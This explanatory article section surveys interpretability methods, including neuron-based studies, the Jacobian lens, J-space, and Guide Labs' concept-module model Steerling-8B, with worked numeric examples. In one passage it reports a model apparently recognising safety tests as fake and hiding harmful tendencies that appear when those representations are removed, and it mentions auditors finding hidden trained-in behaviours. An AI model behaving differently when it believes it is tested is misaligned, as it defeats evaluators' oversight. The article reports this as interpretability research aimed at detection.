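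Shone and Dunlap estimate that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This answers much of the objection about mixed inputs, since many unrelated triggers can lead to one contribution. But the figure is a share of contributions, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. It also depends on the J-lens, which can miss a contribution that doesn't affect which words the model tends to write.

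They tested whether blocks share a common code by moving neurons' outputs to other blocks, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If concept vectors behaved the same way, a map of a million concepts in a 70-billion-parameter model could store one vector per concept instead of one for each of the model's 80 blocks, which would cut the map's size from 1.3 terabytes to about 16 gigabytes.

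The objection about facts still partly holds. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers can therefore interpret the neurons involved in a fact, even though they can't point to one that holds it.

The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), treats each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and the J-lens words for their outputs. In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained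 methods.

These results make neurons attractive as a first step, since trying them doesn't require collecting examples or training anything. Labels for neurons may also remain valid after a model is fine-tuned. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into the models. A model trained from scratch, however, has different neurons and needs new labels.

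### Two million neurons and a billion concepts

Even if every neuron could be interpreted perfectly, there would be too few for each concept to have its own. Olah guessed that Claude 3.0 Sonnet has at least a hundred times as many concepts as the 13 million entries his team had extracted, which would be more than a billion. A model with 2.3 million neurons and a billion concepts would have more than 400 concepts per neuron. Most concepts would have to be combinations of neurons, like New York City in the earlier example.

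The 2.3 million neurons form about 2.6 trillion pairs, so there is plenty of room for this. But someone would then have to decide which combinations count as concepts and test those, which is another form of the inventory problem. Nanda makes a similar point about safety. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron for pointed objects, when active together with one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Knowing what each neuron does would not reveal the plan.

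A map built on neurons also covers only the feed-forward layers, so a full account of how a model reaches an answer would have to include the attention heads.

### The J-lens, step by step

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its labels from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

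They start with the activation h of one token at one block and ask how a tiny change in it would alter the final activations of that token and every later one. The answer is a matrix called the Jacobian, which contains the effect of each number in h on each number in a final activation. They compute such matrices for 1,000 ordinary prompts and average them over prompts, starting tokens and later tokens:

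J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which rescales the result and scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W contains the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. The words with the highest scores form the readout.

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose that in one prompt the final activation for h = (x, y) is (x + y, y), and in another it is (x − y, y). The average is (x, y), because the effect of y on the first number cancels. If (0.6, 0.8) scores the word "sad" and (0.8, −0.6) scores "Boston", then without the rescaling, the activation (3, 1) gives "sad" a score of 2.6 and "Boston" a score of 1.8. If those are the only two words in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 69% for "sad" and 31% for "Boston".

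Each row of the matrix WJ is a vector for one token in the vocabulary, so the method produces a labelled vector for every token at every block. It needs no contrasting prompts and no language model to write labels. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the J matrices for all 80 blocks would take up about 11 gigabytes. Backpropagation gives one row of J at a time, so each prompt needs 8,192 backward passes. With prompts of 100 tokens, this takes roughly 250 GPU-hours on the A100 processors assumed earlier, regardless of how many tokens' vectors are used.

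### What the J-lens found

The readouts often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, they found "halfway" and "done" alongside words such as "thoughts". In other examples, the words showed that the model had detected a bug in code, inferred a protein's function from its sequence, or identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In safety tests, "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared when the output mentioned nothing of the kind. So did "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had been hidden.

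Gurnee and colleagues also edited activations by swapping their components along two words' vectors and leaving everything else unchanged. In the example above, the swap gives "sad" a component of 1.8 and "Boston" 2.6, so (3, 1) becomes (3.16, −0.12). Anthropic concludes from such interventions that these representations help cause the model's answers on reasoning tasks. For example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. The scores for the 512 steered concepts don't provide comparable evidence.

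They use the name J-space for the set of activations that a few of these vectors can add up to. They compare it to the small workspace that many brain processes share in one neuroscience theory, though the map does not depend on that comparison. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and points out that the findings do not settle whether models have subjective experience.

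Unspoken reasoning is of practical interest because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking whole models into understandable parts, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. For a team with that aim, a tool that reads some of this reasoning now is more useful than a complete map later.

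### Concepts without a word to come

The J-lens measures only how an activation would change the words the model writes, now or later, on average across contexts. It can therefore miss concepts that the model uses. Information that a subject is plural may make "are" more likely in one sentence and "were" in another, and the model may use the length of a line to decide where to break it without becoming more likely to mention the length. In the small example, the number y affected the first output in each prompt, but averaging removed the effect.

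Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. So the J-lens is better suited to reading what a model is reasoning about than to listing everything it has learned.

The vocabulary is another limit, because Llama 3 has only about 128,000 tokens, many of them fragments of words, far fewer than a million concepts. The concept "fear of marriage" takes several tokens. An activation might give high scores to "fear" and "marriage", but those words alone don't show whether someone fears marriage or has a marriage full of fear. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train one copy of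 a model to describe an activation in free text and another to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The descriptions can be whole sentences, but the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

The lens also works only in part of the network. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the blocks, and in the last few they switch to showing the next token. An improved version called the J++ lens may reduce the noise, though Anthropic described it in October 2026 as an early result. Some tokens contribute very noisy Jacobians to the original lens's average, so the new method sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly serves to discard the noisy clusters.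 The method still combines the Jacobians into one matrix per block, so it keeps the original lens's assumption that a concept has the same average effect at every strength.

### Building the concepts in

Guide Labs, an AI company, avoids searching for concepts afterwards by training a model to use named ones. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the design behind its model Steerling-8B. A concept module sits between the last block and the step that scores output tokens. It turns the final activation h into a probability kᵢ for each named concept and uⱼ for each unnamed one. Each concept has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the module builds a new activation from them:

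h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ

The model scores tokens from h̄ instead of h, so every score is a sum of contributions from individual concepts. Suppose the vector for the word "lonely" is (1, 1). If sadness has a probability of 0.9 and the vector (2, 1), it contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If an unnamed concept has a probability of 0.5 and the vector (1, −3), it contributes 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the total is 1.7. Setting the probability of sadness to zero lowers the score to exactly −1, because no later blocks alter the effect.

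Training combines the usual prediction loss with three others. The first teaches the named concepts from labels that list which concepts occur in a chunk of text but not where. If the probabilities of sadness on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability that it occurs on at least one of them is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training pushes this number towards the label. The second discourages named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information. The third trains the unnamed concepts to supply the part of h that the named ones leave out.

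The names come from a system called Atlas. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. Training ties each name to a vector from the start, so they don't have to be matched afterwards. Coverage is still a problem, because 33,000 concepts is about 3% of a million, and the tags describe what texts are about, so they may miss strategies that a model develops for itself.

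### What Guide Labs reports about cost

Guide Labs reported all the performance figures for Steerling-8B itself. The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and the company projects that this share will be below 1% in its largest models. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models had more training and used different data.

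A better comparison is between models trained with and without the module on the same data. Guide Labs found a small offset that did not grow with scale across a more than 1,000-fold range of compute. Ismail and colleagues had earlier called this a "fixed tax", but it is fixed as a proportion of compute. For example, if loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of 0.05, a model whose loss is 1% higher needs about 22% more compute to catch up, whatever its size. That would be a large expense in a very expensive training run. The actual penalty may differ from this example, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model can't show whether the trend continues to the largest models.

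Guide Labs also claims that models become more interpretable as they grow, because larger ones predict the named concepts more accurately and rely on them for more of each prediction. The 2025 study found that concept detection stayed about the same across model sizes, although the separation between concepts and the rest of the representation improved. The two findings may be compatible, since the newer experiments cover more compute. But the claim of improvement is recent and rests on measures the company chose.

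For a map, the share of an answer that the named concepts explain matters more than how many named concepts there are. The 2025 design has many more unnamed concepts than named ones, and the later version also has a residual, the part of the activation that the concepts don't account for. An answer could come with a list of named contributions even if it depended mostly on the unnamed concepts and the residual.

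The blocks before the module remain an ordinary transformer. The module can show that the concept of deception raised a word's score, but not which earlier steps made the model represent deception or whether one concept led to another. It also has to be part of the model during training, so a company that wanted such a map of an existing production model would have to train a new model.
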